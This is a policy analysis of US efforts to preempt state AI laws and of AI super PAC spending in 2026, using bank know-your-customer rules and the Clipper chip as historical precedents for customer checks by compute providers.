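The idea of banning state AI laws seems to have started with Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank funded partly by Google and Amazon. In May 2024 Thierer proposed a "learning period moratorium" on such laws. A year later House Republicans put a ten-year ban into President Trump's main budget bill, which passed the House by one vote. They offered no federal rule in place of the state laws.

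A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, whereas most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But everything in a budget bill must concern the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz tied the ban on state AI laws to $500 million of new money for broadband. A state that took any of this money and kept regulating AI would have risked its whole share of a $42.5 billion broadband programme. Obsolete calculated that Montana's share equalled 22% of its state budget, and New York's 0.3%. The threat was therefore weakest against New York, one of the states most likely to regulate AI.

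Forty state attorneys general, dozens of Republican officials and more than 140 civil society groups opposed the ban. Cruz tried to win over Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican critic, by shortening the ban to five years and exempting some child-safety laws, but the deal collapsed. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, since Cruz also voted for removal once the ban was clearly going to fail.

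### The executive order and the bills of 2026

By August, OpenAI, Meta and Google were again pressing the White House and Congress to block state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). Five states, including Texas and California, had passed significant AI laws. House leaders considered adding preemption to the 2026 defence bill, but the bill left out both preemption and the GAIN AI Act.

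President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and declare states that had them ineligible for some broadband money. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state laws, and the Federal Trade Commission was to explain how consumer protection law applied to AI. Six months later, Commerce had published neither the list nor the funding notice, and the Federal Trade Commission had issued no statement, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group. The Federal Communications Commission could not start until Commerce had finished.

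The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). EPIC is right about the president. An agency can override state law, but only with powers Congress has given it, and Congress has passed no general AI law. The order therefore depends on lawsuits and threats to withhold money. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* describes Colorado as the court test case. The state's consumer protection law required companies to keep data on hiring to show that their AI did not discriminate, a requirement unrelated to supplying compute.

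The administration has also directly pressured Republican allies in Florida and Utah to drop state bills, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*.

Proposals in Congress became less one-sided. Blackburn released a bill on child safety, platform liability and intellectual property. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework urging Congress to adopt a national rulebook, but Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) notes that the framework changed no law. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would be audited twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections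 for Three Years* (2026).

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). None of these proposals is known to have become law by early December 2026.

### Whether a national rule is a good idea

A developer sells the same model in all 50 states, so one large state can in effect set policy for people who never voted for its legislators. Supporters of preemption count 57 definitions of AI in state legislation, which burden small companies most. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asked only for temporary and targeted preemption while Congress prepares a lasting framework.

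The argument for a national rule is particularly strong for compute. If only California required customer checks, a developer who wanted to avoid them could rent a cluster from an operator elsewhere. A federal requirement would cover every American operator.

The main argument against preemption is that Congress may never pass the promised replacement. California adopted a data privacy law in 2018 despite similar warnings about a patchwork of state rules, and six years later Congress still had not passed a national equivalent. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, told Obsolete that companies tell states to wait for federal action and then block it in Congress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the 2025 moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" because it would have left neither state nor federal rules in place.

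State laws also differ more than they conflict. When Obsolete asked a leading supporter of the moratorium for two laws that required incompatible actions, the supporter offered none. Colorado requires employers to keep hiring data and California gives residents the right to have their data deleted, but California makes an exception for data that another law requires a company to keep. Companies usually follow the strictest rule everywhere. Just Security adds that the industry turned to preemption only after states had rejected, with nearly 100 measures in 38 states, its claim that existing laws were enough.

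Preempting state AI laws is easiest to defend when Congress passes a federal rule of similar strength at the same time. A promise to write one later is worth much less, because companies that no longer face state laws would have little reason to accept a federal one.

### What the five large firms did

Companies stated their positions most clearly in early 2025, when they sent the White House suggestions for its AI Action Plan. Google asked the government to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development". Meta wanted the government to override state laws that conflicted with the administration's "pro-innovation agenda". Amazon complained about a patchwork but did not explicitly request preemption, and Microsoft did not mention the subject.

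The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and none of the four companies would comment, AppleInsider notes. But Chip Pickering, who runs the trade association INCOMPAS, openly promoted the ban on behalf of members that included all four. Amazon's cloud division and Meta had joined the association's AI lobbying group earlier that year, according to Harici's *Big Tech lobbies for a 10-year ban on state-level AI regulations*.

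The table also lists each company's total federal lobbying spending for 2025, from Bloomberg's figures in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The totals cover every issue, not just preemption.

| Company | In its own name | Through others | All lobbying, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Complained about a patchwork of state laws | Lobbyists reportedly backed the moratorium; cloud division joined INCOMPAS's AI group | $17.9 million |
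| Google | Asked for preemption of state rules on frontier AI | Lobbyists reportedly backed the moratorium | $13.1 million |
| Meta | Asked for preemption of conflicting state laws | Same, and funded a group that advertised for the moratorium | $26.3 million |
| Microsoft | Did not mention preemption | Lobbyists reportedly backed the moratorium | $9.4 million |
| Nvidia | Huang criticised state AI laws in December 2025 | No part in the moratorium reported | About $5 million |

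Microsoft's record is the hardest to interpret. It did not formally oppose SB 1047, and it did not belong to TechNet, the trade group that suggested a moratorium on state laws about frontier models. In January 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group Microsoft did belong to, called for federal law to override state law only on issues where Congress had set a national approach, according to MLex's *Business Software Alliance calls for US AI law 'preemption with precision'* (2026). If the Financial Times was right, Microsoft had privately supported a much broader ban a few months earlier.

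Nvidia's filings suggest that it has a different priority, export controls. It and AMD lobbied on changes to those controls in early 2026, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

The most aggressive push for preemption may have come from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, rather than from compute providers. A technology lobbyist told Obsolete that the moratorium was a "fluke" that came from the firm. The lobbyist said the large technology companies wanted the same thing but worried about seeming greedy. The lobbyist had some interest in blaming an outsider, but the account fits the public record, since Andreessen Horowitz had openly asked for a federal law to override state restrictions on developing models.

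### Super PACs and their donors

An ordinary political action committee (PAC) may give a candidate only a few thousand dollars per election. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited amounts, as long as it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. It must disclose its donors, but it can receive money from a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret.

The AI groups copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to reward friendly candidates in both parties and attack critics. Fairshake's advertisements did not have to be about cryptocurrency. Before a Texas primary in March 2026, an AI super PAC spent about $372,000 to promote the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The advertisement mentioned technology investment but not AI.

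Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It favors light regulation and a single national standard. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

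The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. In early 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money not be used on elections, but that Amodei personally gave $1 million. Anthropic may believe in the rules it supports and also expect them to hurt OpenAI. Molly White, who tracks technology companies' political spending, told WYSU (2026) that the conflict "really mirrors the corporate competition" between the two developers.

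Meta has its own super PACs, with $65 million to spend according to Sludge (2026). Sataua's list of main donors includes none of the other four large firms.

### What the money bought

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, by White's count. Much of it went to a Manhattan congressional primary in which Alex Bores, a New York legislator and co-author of the state's RAISE Act, was running. The two main networks spent $21.3 million for or against him, or 42% of their primary spending, according to Sledge. The figures below come from Sataua, who counts slightly more for that race.

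| Race | Leading the Future and its allies | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | None reported | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th district, House | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
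| Montana 1st district, House | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | None reported | Flint lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | None reported | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

Leading the Future defeated Bores but gained little in policy. The winner, Micah Lasher, then pledged to pursue the same AI rules, according to Fortune (2026).

Both networks had excellent records in the primaries. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries and only one had lost, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake, the crypto group, inflated its record, which is easy to do, by backing candidates who were already favourites. It won all 74 of those races but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and it spent about half of its $154.5 million backing candidates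 who lost.

According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

A national swing against Republicans explains the losses better than AI does. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and most Republicans backed by either network lost, including those with support from the pro-safety side. The losses therefore do not prove that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. The money probably did some harm to Graham in South Carolina, because her opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Voters showed clearer opposition to AI data centres, rejecting them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that day. That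 opposition may matter more to compute providers than any customer check, because it limits how much they can build.

### A reaction to compute duties or to AI regulation?

Duties on compute providers do not appear to have provoked this campaign, because its targets included none. No state had such a duty in force. Commerce's customer-identification rule, the chip export controls and the plans for location checks were all federal, so a ban on state laws would not have affected them. Public Citizen counted more than 200 state laws that the moratorium would probably have overridden, and the attorneys general were worried about losing rules on deepfakes, phone scams and software that sets rents.

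SB 1047 is the campaign's closest link to compute, because the bill included customer checks. According to Obsolete, the bill probably did much to inspire the push for preemption, but most opposition to the bill concerned developers' duties. Leading the Future's main target, Bores, had co-written a law that placed no duties on compute providers. The campaign is therefore good evidence that AI regulation in general provokes resistance, but weak evidence about compute-level duties in particular.

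Its effect on later rules is also uncertain. In 2025 the moratorium's sponsors offered nothing in return for ten years without state laws. That attempt failed, and by June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan were offering audits in return for three years. The later proposal looks stronger, but a change in procedure could account for much of the difference. The 2025 moratorium was part of a budget bill that needed no Democratic votes, while an ordinary bill usually needs some to pass the Senate.

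The moratorium may also have lost the industry some allies. Prominent Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi had helped defeat SB 1047, but a political consultant working against the moratorium told Obsolete that the fight had made it harder for national Democrats to oppose state AI rules. Even so, Governor Hochul signed a weakened RAISE Act six months later. With Democrats due to take over both chambers of Congress in January 2027, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but considers a federal standard now possible.

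## Banks and the duty to know their customers

American banks have kept records on their customers for the government since 1970, so the outcome of each fight over this duty is now known. Banking rules are also the closest precedent for customer checks by cloud companies, because the Commerce Department modelled its 2024 cloud proposal on them.

### The law the banks took to court

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 limits bank secrecy. It lets the Treasury require banks to keep records useful in criminal or tax investigations and to report cash transactions above a set amount, now $10,000.

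The California Bankers Association, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several bank customers sued. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary, they mainly argued that a bank copying records on the Treasury's orders acts as a government agent and therefore "seizes" its customers' records in breach of the Fourth Amendment. A lower court upheld the record keeping but blocked the reports on domestic transactions. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld both. It also rejected the banks' complaint about cost. Bank of America had spent about $392,000 on copying records in 1971, roughly 0.2% of its net income.

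In 1976 the Court added that customers have no constitutional right to privacy in records held by their bank. Congress responded with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which gave customers some protection by setting procedures for federal agencies that want to see their records. The act left the banks' own duties unchanged. Murphy (2001) points out in *Banking's Proposed "Know Your Customer" Rules*, written for Congress, that it exempted any report that another federal law requires.

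Congress made money laundering a crime in 1986, and federal examiners began checking banks' compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act in 1987. From 1996, banks also had to file a suspicious activity report on certain transactions of $5,000 or more. A transaction could be suspicious because it was out of character for the customer, which a bank could judge only if it knew something about that customer.

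### What the regulators proposed in 1998

On 7 December 1998, four federal bank regulators proposed to make this implied duty explicit. According to the Federal Reserve (1998), each bank would have needed a written "Know Your Customer" programme by April 2000, with systems to

- establish who its customers were, including the people who ultimately owned an account,
- find out where their money came from,
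- determine their normal and expected transactions,
- monitor accounts for transactions that did not fit, and
- report suspicious ones under the existing rules.

The regulators let each bank adjust the work to the risk a customer posed. For a customer whose only income was a salary, the bank could record "payroll deposits" as the source of funds and watch only for transactions above some limit. For a wealthy client who received money from several countries, it might have to review nearly every transaction. Murphy links the proposal to revelations that Citibank's private bank had helped the brother of a former Mexican president move large sums to Switzerland.

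The Federal Reserve expected a rule for every bank to help those that already asked such questions, because they had found it hard to persuade customers to answer when competitors did not ask. But every bank and banking group that commented opposed it, according to *Minimum Security Devices and Procedures and Bank Secrecy Act Compliance* (1999) by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The FDIC insures bank deposits and was one of the four regulators.

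### Who sent a quarter of a million comments

The FDIC received 254,394 comments, of which 105 supported the proposal. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, received more than 16,000, almost all hostile, according to its *"Know Your Customer" Requirements* (1999). Most came from private citizens who saw the plan as an invasion of privacy.

Political groups organised much of the opposition. On 17 February 1999 the Libertarian Party, a small party that favours minimal government, opened a website that let visitors send objections directly to the FDIC. *Know Your Customer regulation is wounded -- but is it dead?* (Libertarian Party, 1999) reported that the site produced 171,268 comments in less than three weeks, about two thirds of the FDIC's total. A party spokesman later claimed 71%. Both figures come from the party, which had a reason to boast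 because the campaign gave it a list of potential donors and members. The ACLU (1999), which ran a similar campaign, counted the conservative Eagle Forum and the consumer group Consumers Union among the opponents.

Olson's theory would not predict this, since millions of bank customers each had a small stake and the banks had a large one. The website helped to overcome this problem by letting people object in a few clicks. Banks seem to have joined a public revolt that others led. America's Future (1999), an advocacy group hostile to the rule, wrote that the American Bankers Association, the industry's main lobby, had followed "the lead of the public and state banking associations". American Banker's *Privacy Advocates Make Hay From Failed Laundering Rule* reported that the association's senior counsel afterwards accused the ACLU of inflaming the issue.

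Support inside government collapsed before the comment period ended. The Senate voted 88 to 0 to support dropping the rule, although the vote had no legal force. John Hawke, who had become Comptroller of the Currency the day after his agency published the proposal, told a House subcommittee on 4 March that it should be withdrawn (Hawke 1999, *The Proposed "Know Your Customer" Rule*). He feared that customers would see their banks as an extension of the police. About 10 million people who received federal payments had no bank account, and almost a quarter of them gave confidentiality as a reason. Hawke also expected customers to move to brokers and money market funds, which the rule did not cover. He expected regulators to overwhelm small banks with rulings about details such as expired driving licences.

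All four agencies withdrew the proposal on 23 March 1999. The FDIC gave "the overwhelming objections raised by the public" as its reason. This is much better evidence of why the proposal failed than we have for the stalled cloud rule, though the FDIC credited the public more than the banks. The OCC still wanted banks to identify their customers voluntarily, and said most national banks already did.

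### How customer identification became law

When Murphy updated her account of the failed proposal on 31 August 2001, new bills were pending in Congress, mostly about foreign money. One would have let the Treasury impose special record-keeping duties on dealings with suspect countries, and another would have required closer checks on foreigners' private-banking accounts, but neither would have created a general duty to identify customers.

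The attacks of 11 September came eleven days later. On 3 October the American Bankers Association told Congress that it would support new laws. In the association's testimony, *Bankers' Testimony at Hearing on Freezing Terrorists' Assets*, Yingling (2001) recalled the 1998 fight and said new legislation could be "both targeted and effective" without raising the same concerns. He asked for better ways to identify account holders, particularly foreigners, and stronger legal protection for banks that reported suspicions. He also wanted the laws to cover all providers of financial services, which would address one of the banks' main objections in 1999, that customers would leave for less regulated competitors.

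President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act on 26 October 2001. Section 326 required the Treasury to set minimum standards for identifying anyone who opens an account. The Treasury and the bank regulators issued the rule in May 2003, and banks had to comply by October. The table compares the 2003 rule with the 1998 proposal and shows when the duties missing from the 2003 rule returned.

| Duty | 1998 proposal | 2003 rule | Later or separate rules |
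|---|---|---|---|
| Identify new customers | Yes, by methods each bank chose | Yes: name, address, date of birth and identification number, then verification | Still required |
| Identify existing customers | From account data, with full checks for risky ones | Exempt if the bank reasonably believes it knows them | No general repeat check |
| Identify the people behind a company account | Yes, depending on risk | Only in some higher-risk cases | 2016 rule: owners of at least 25%, and one person in control |
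| Find the source of funds | Yes, depending on risk | No | Patriot Act: large private-banking accounts held by foreigners |
| Determine expected transactions | Yes | No | 2016 rule: a risk profile of each customer |
| Monitor accounts | Yes | No | 2016 rule: yes |
| Report suspicious transactions | Under the 1996 rules | Left to the 1996 rules | Still required |
| Check names against official terrorist lists | No | Yes, once the government designates a list | Same |
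| Firms covered | Banks and thrifts, with credit unions to follow | Banks and credit unions, with matching rules for brokers and mutual funds | Similar |

The 2003 rule kept the identity check and made it more specific. It omitted the profiles and account monitoring, which had caused most of the alarm about privacy. This suggests that the 1999 revolt had a lasting effect, although Congress had asked only for identification.

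The effect was temporary. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which administers the Bank Secrecy Act, proposed profiles and monitoring again in 2014 and received only about 140 comments. Banks had to comply from May 2018, 18 years later than originally proposed. The delay was shorter in practice, because examiners had for years expected banks to do much of this work. FinCEN cited those expectations in defending the rule, much as the Federal Reserve had done in 1998.

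### Moving the burden to companies

The 2016 rule made banks ask who owned each company that opened an account. But banks had little to check the answer against, because most American states let people form a company without naming its owners. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how easy it was to set up an anonymous company. Posing as consultants, they emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients around the world. Nearly half of the replies included no request for proper identification, and American firms were among the laxest.

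Congress responded in January 2021 by passing the Corporate Transparency Act as part of the annual defence bill, overriding President Trump's veto of that bill. The act required companies to report their owners to a confidential FinCEN registry. Banks had good reason to support it, since it made companies responsible for supplying information that banks already had to collect. Banks were also exempt from reporting their own owners, as were insurers, listed companies and large operating businesses, according to Sidley's *Updates on Corporate Transparency Act Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023).

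The banks then lobbied to make the registry stricter. FinCEN had suggested letting companies tick a box marked "unknown" instead of giving an owner's details. The bankers' association objected that missing information would make the registry "of little value to banks", according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA voices concern about possible beneficial ownership reporting gaps* (2023), and FinCEN agreed to require an answer in every field. In December 2023, FinCEN also let banks use the data for purposes beyond customer checks, such as sanctions screening, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2023). The banks, which were already regulated and had a compliance system, were now asking the government to regulate others more closely, as Patashnik's work on policy feedback would predict.

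Resistance came instead from small companies. The law covered about 32.6 million of them, and FinCEN estimated that a simple first report would cost about $85, which is small for each company but billions of dollars in total. Small-business associations already existed to organise the opposition. In March 2024 a federal judge in Alabama ruled the law unconstitutional, but exempted only the association that had sued and its members. A judge in Texas blocked the law nationwide that December, four weeks before most companies had to report. The Supreme Court lifted the Texas order on 23 January 2025, three days after Trump returned to office, but a second order kept the requirement on hold until February.

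The new administration ended the dispute in March 2025, when the Treasury stopped enforcing the law against Americans and issued an interim rule exempting all domestic companies. An appeals court overturned the Alabama ruling in December 2025, so the challengers gained mainly from the court orders that had postponed the deadline into the term of a president who opposed the requirement.

FinCEN announced a final rule on 11 August 2026 that made the exemption permanent. The rule took effect three days later, although the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found that the law required a 60-day wait (*Department of the Treasury, Financial Crimes Enforcement Network*, 2026). About 28,000 foreign companies still have to report, according to *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn* (Randall, 2026). FinCEN plans to delete about 15 million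 existing reports by February 2027.

A coalition of 21 attorneys general, led by Oregon's Dan Rayfield, sued on 27 October 2026 (Nguyen, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats*). The states argue that an agency cannot repeal a law by exempting more than 99.9% of the companies it covers, and that the same law obliges FinCEN to keep the data. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has defended the exemption as ending a burden on law-abiding owners "without compromising our national security" (Singh, 2026, *Trump administration sued over rollback of corporate ownership reporting rules*). The states have asked the court to stop the data from being deleted while the case continues (Sidley, *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*). No ruling is known as of early December 2026, and the exemption remains in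 force.

### Which of the banks' warnings came true

The banks were right that the work would burden small institutions most. In *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), the GAO estimated that 11 banks each spent between about $14,000 and $21 million on complying with the Bank Secrecy Act in 2018. This was about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest. Checking customers accounted for 29% of the cost on average, slightly more than reporting. The sample is too small to represent the whole industry, but it suggests that the cost is not ruinous, even for small banks.

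Hawke was also right about the paperwork. By 2014 the manual federal examiners used to check banks' compliance was more than 400 pages long.

His fear that customers would lose confidence in banks has little support. In the FDIC's household surveys, 7.6% of American households had no bank account in 2009, and 4.2% had none in 2023. The surveys began after the 2003 rule, and many other things affect the figure, but they don't show households leaving banks. The warning that customers would leave for brokers was never properly tested, because the 2003 rules also covered brokers.

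Banks closed many customers' accounts. A bank earns little from a small cash business and risks a large fine if the business turns out to be laundering money, so closing the account may be cheaper than investigating it. The GAO surveyed banks along the Mexican border for *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018). An estimated 80% (margin of error 11 points) had closed accounts for reasons related to money-laundering risk. The survey could not establish how many of those customers were innocent.

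*Too many reports.* The economist Előd Takáts explained in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) why heavy fines can make banks' reports less useful. A bank that wants to keep its costs down will report a transaction when

p × F > c

where p is the chance that the transaction is criminal, F is the fine for missing it and c is the cost of filing a report. If the fine is $1 million and a report costs $1,000, it pays to report anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being criminal. The bank would therefore report a group of 1,000 transactions even if it expected only two to involve a crime. Investigators then have to find those two.

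The number of reports has grown, as the theory predicts. Yingling told Congress that banks had filed about 600,000 suspicious activity reports since 1996, or roughly 110,000 a year. FinCEN received 4.6 million in 2023, including those from casinos and other businesses. For *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby for large banks, surveyed 19 institutions. Among those that tracked follow-up inquiries from law enforcement, a median of 4% of reports led to one. But that figure understates how much the reports are used, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. In the GAO's 2020 study, 72% of the staff surveyed at six federal law enforcement agencies said they had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations.

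### What the checks achieve

In 1999 many commenters doubted that the rule would stop money laundering. The evidence on whether such checks work is still poor, partly because nobody can observe how much laundering there would have been without them. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (2011) combined earlier estimates to put the amount laundered worldwide in 2009 at $1.6 trillion, and estimated that governments seized less than 1% of criminal proceeds. That rate is discouraging, but it does not measure how many crimes the checks deter or how many convictions depend on the records.

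The attacks that led to the 2003 rule offer weak support for it. Staff of the 9/11 Commission found in 2004 that the hijackers had opened American bank accounts in their own names, using passports. An identity check would have confirmed who they were without revealing what they planned. Bank records did help investigators trace the plot afterwards. Identity checks generally make a known suspect easier to follow, but they are much less useful for picking an unknown one out of millions.

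### How far the comparison with compute holds

Banks and compute providers are both intermediaries that can identify a customer more easily than they can judge its intentions, and both face customers who hide behind front companies. A cloud company that had to identify a customer's owners would have the same trouble as a bank, and the emptying of the FinCEN registry removes a source that might eventually have helped it check them. The requirement would probably also burden small firms, as it does in banking.

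A large bank has tens of millions of customers and cannot investigate most of them, so it relies on software and files many reports. If the duty had a high threshold, and covered only customers with enough compute to train a frontier model, a provider would have a handful to check and could assign a person to each. The risks of over-reporting and mass account closures are therefore weak arguments against such a rule. They are much stronger arguments against the Commerce Department's proposal, whose identity checks had no threshold. Under that proposal, a provider that feared penalties might refuse small customers from certain countries, as banks did along the border.

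Banks also depend more on the state than cloud companies do. They need a licence to operate, and regulators can revoke it after a conviction for money laundering. The government insures their deposits, and the Federal Reserve lends to them in a crisis. Cloud companies need no comparable licence and receive no such support, so officials have fewer ways to reward cooperation or punish refusal.

The banks' victory in 1999 was incomplete because regulators already supervised them. In the months before and after it, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York investigated several international banks and imposed duties on them that, according to Murphy, closely resembled those in the withdrawn rule. It could do this one bank at a time, under its existing powers. The Commerce Department has no examiners who regularly inspect cloud companies, so it could not have enforced its unfinished customer checks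 in the same way.

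## Telephone companies, wiretapping rules and the Clipper chip

In the early 1990s the US government wanted more from the telephone industry than the customer records it required of banks. It wanted equipment built so that police with a court order could listen in. The FBI feared that digital switches and cheap encryption would make wiretaps useless. To deal with encryption, it backed the Clipper chip, which the White House announced in April 1993. The chip would have given the government a spare key to encrypted calls, but it failed. To deal with digital switches, the FBI backed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), which is still in force and requires telephone companies to keep their networks easy to tap.

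### A spare key for every telephone

The Clipper plan began with an AT&T box that sat between a telephone's base and its handset and encrypted calls. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, designed a chip to replace the box's ordinary encryption. In a briefing for the White House, FBI director Sessions (1993) described a plan to buy 9,000 of the boxes for about $9 million. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) describes the purchase as AT&T's reward for cooperating. AT&T recalled the original model.

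The new chip's key was 80 bits long, against 56 bits in the original, so an eavesdropper would have had to try about 16 million times as many keys (2²⁴). In exchange, the government kept a copy of each chip's permanent key, an arrangement called key escrow. A wiretap would have worked as follows:

1. Two telephones agree on a session key, a random number used for one call.
2. The chip encrypts a copy of the session key with its own permanent key. It sends this copy down the line with the chip's serial number, in a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field.
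3. Police tapping the line open the block with a key common to all Clipper chips and read the serial number.
4. They take their legal authorisation to two government agencies, each of which holds half of that chip's permanent key.
5. They combine the halves, recover the session key and decrypt the call.

Buying a Clipper telephone was voluntary, but the government hoped that its own purchases would create a market. It also offered manufacturers an advantage abroad by letting them export Clipper products freely, while US law treated other strong encryption as a munition that needed an export licence.

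### Who opposed Clipper

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments in July 1993 and received 320, two of them favourable (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, *Doomed to Repeat History?*, 2015). Many commenters did not trust the government to hold the keys. Companies objected that the chips were expensive and came from a single supplier. Some also suspected that the government would later ban other kinds of encryption.

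That suspicion was reasonable. Documents described in EPIC's *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s* show that the FBI believed the government had to make Clipper-type encryption mandatory. In a classified 1992 report quoted in Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, the FBI had already argued for prohibiting encryption that police could not read.

Twenty-six large computer companies, including AT&T, which was making the Clipper telephone, criticised the plan's economics through their trade association. Privacy groups gathered more than 50,000 signatures online, and in a March 1994 poll 80% of Americans opposed the chip. The government had already adopted the technology as a federal standard that February. The standard only made it easier for agencies to buy the chip, and the government still had no way to create demand for it elsewhere.

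### The flaw that Matt Blaze found

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, obtained a card from the NSA with a newer chip in the same family as Clipper. He wanted to know what stopped people from using the strong encryption without sending the block that police needed.

The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid block. But it did not have the sender's permanent key, so it could not verify that the copy of the session key inside the block was genuine. It could check only a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated partly from the session key. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a random block had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A user could generate random blocks, test them on their own chip and send the first one that passed. The receiving chip would accept it, but police would recover nothing from it.

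Blaze circulated his paper in the spring of 1994, and the New York Times reported it on its front page. NIST replied in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that the search took about 28 minutes, too long for setting up a telephone call, and that the flaw did not help outsiders to eavesdrop. Both points were correct, though the delay matters much less for email or stored files. NIST added that anyone who wanted to avoid the police would more likely use another encryption product. Critics had been saying the same since 1993 to argue that Clipper would not catch criminals.

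### Why the government gave up

Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the "final death blow" to the Clipper chip. Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened the end, but that the chip would have failed anyway because it required special hardware when software could encrypt calls for almost nothing.

The sales record supports Blaze's view. AT&T was the only company that made a full Clipper product, and each unit cost more than $1,000. The government was the only major customer, and most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years, Blaze writes in *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*. Resistance and weak demand are hard to separate, because the campaign gave customers a reason not to buy, and a manufacturer that declined to use the chip was both an opponent and a lost customer. But an accessory that cost more than $1,000 and worked only with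 a matching one would have sold slowly even without the controversy.

Key escrow outlived the chip by several years. In 1996 the Clinton administration proposed that private companies hold the keys. A company that promised to build products with recoverable keys could export 56-bit encryption for two years, but it had to show progress every six months to keep its licence. Eleven companies formed an alliance to work on the idea, and more than 50 eventually joined. Their commitment was doubtful. Less than a year later, Jim Bidzos, whose encryption company RSA was a founding member, wrote in the New York Times that the FBI's plan was like handing the government the keys to people's lives.

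In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) declined to endorse key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it. American companies could then argue that foreigners would refuse any product whose decryption keys were available to the US government. The administration stopped pursuing the policy around the end of that year, and in September 1999 it lifted nearly all limits on exporting retail encryption.

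Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people involved in the dispute and concluded that the warning about foreign sales was the main reason the policy ended. Their best witness is Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired President Clinton's committee on encryption and had no obvious motive to flatter the industry. He called the warning "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". A former NSA official disagreed, giving more weight to court rulings on free speech and public anger about privacy. The interviews took place more than 20 years later, and most of the 55 people they approached did not take part, so the finding is persuasive but not conclusive.

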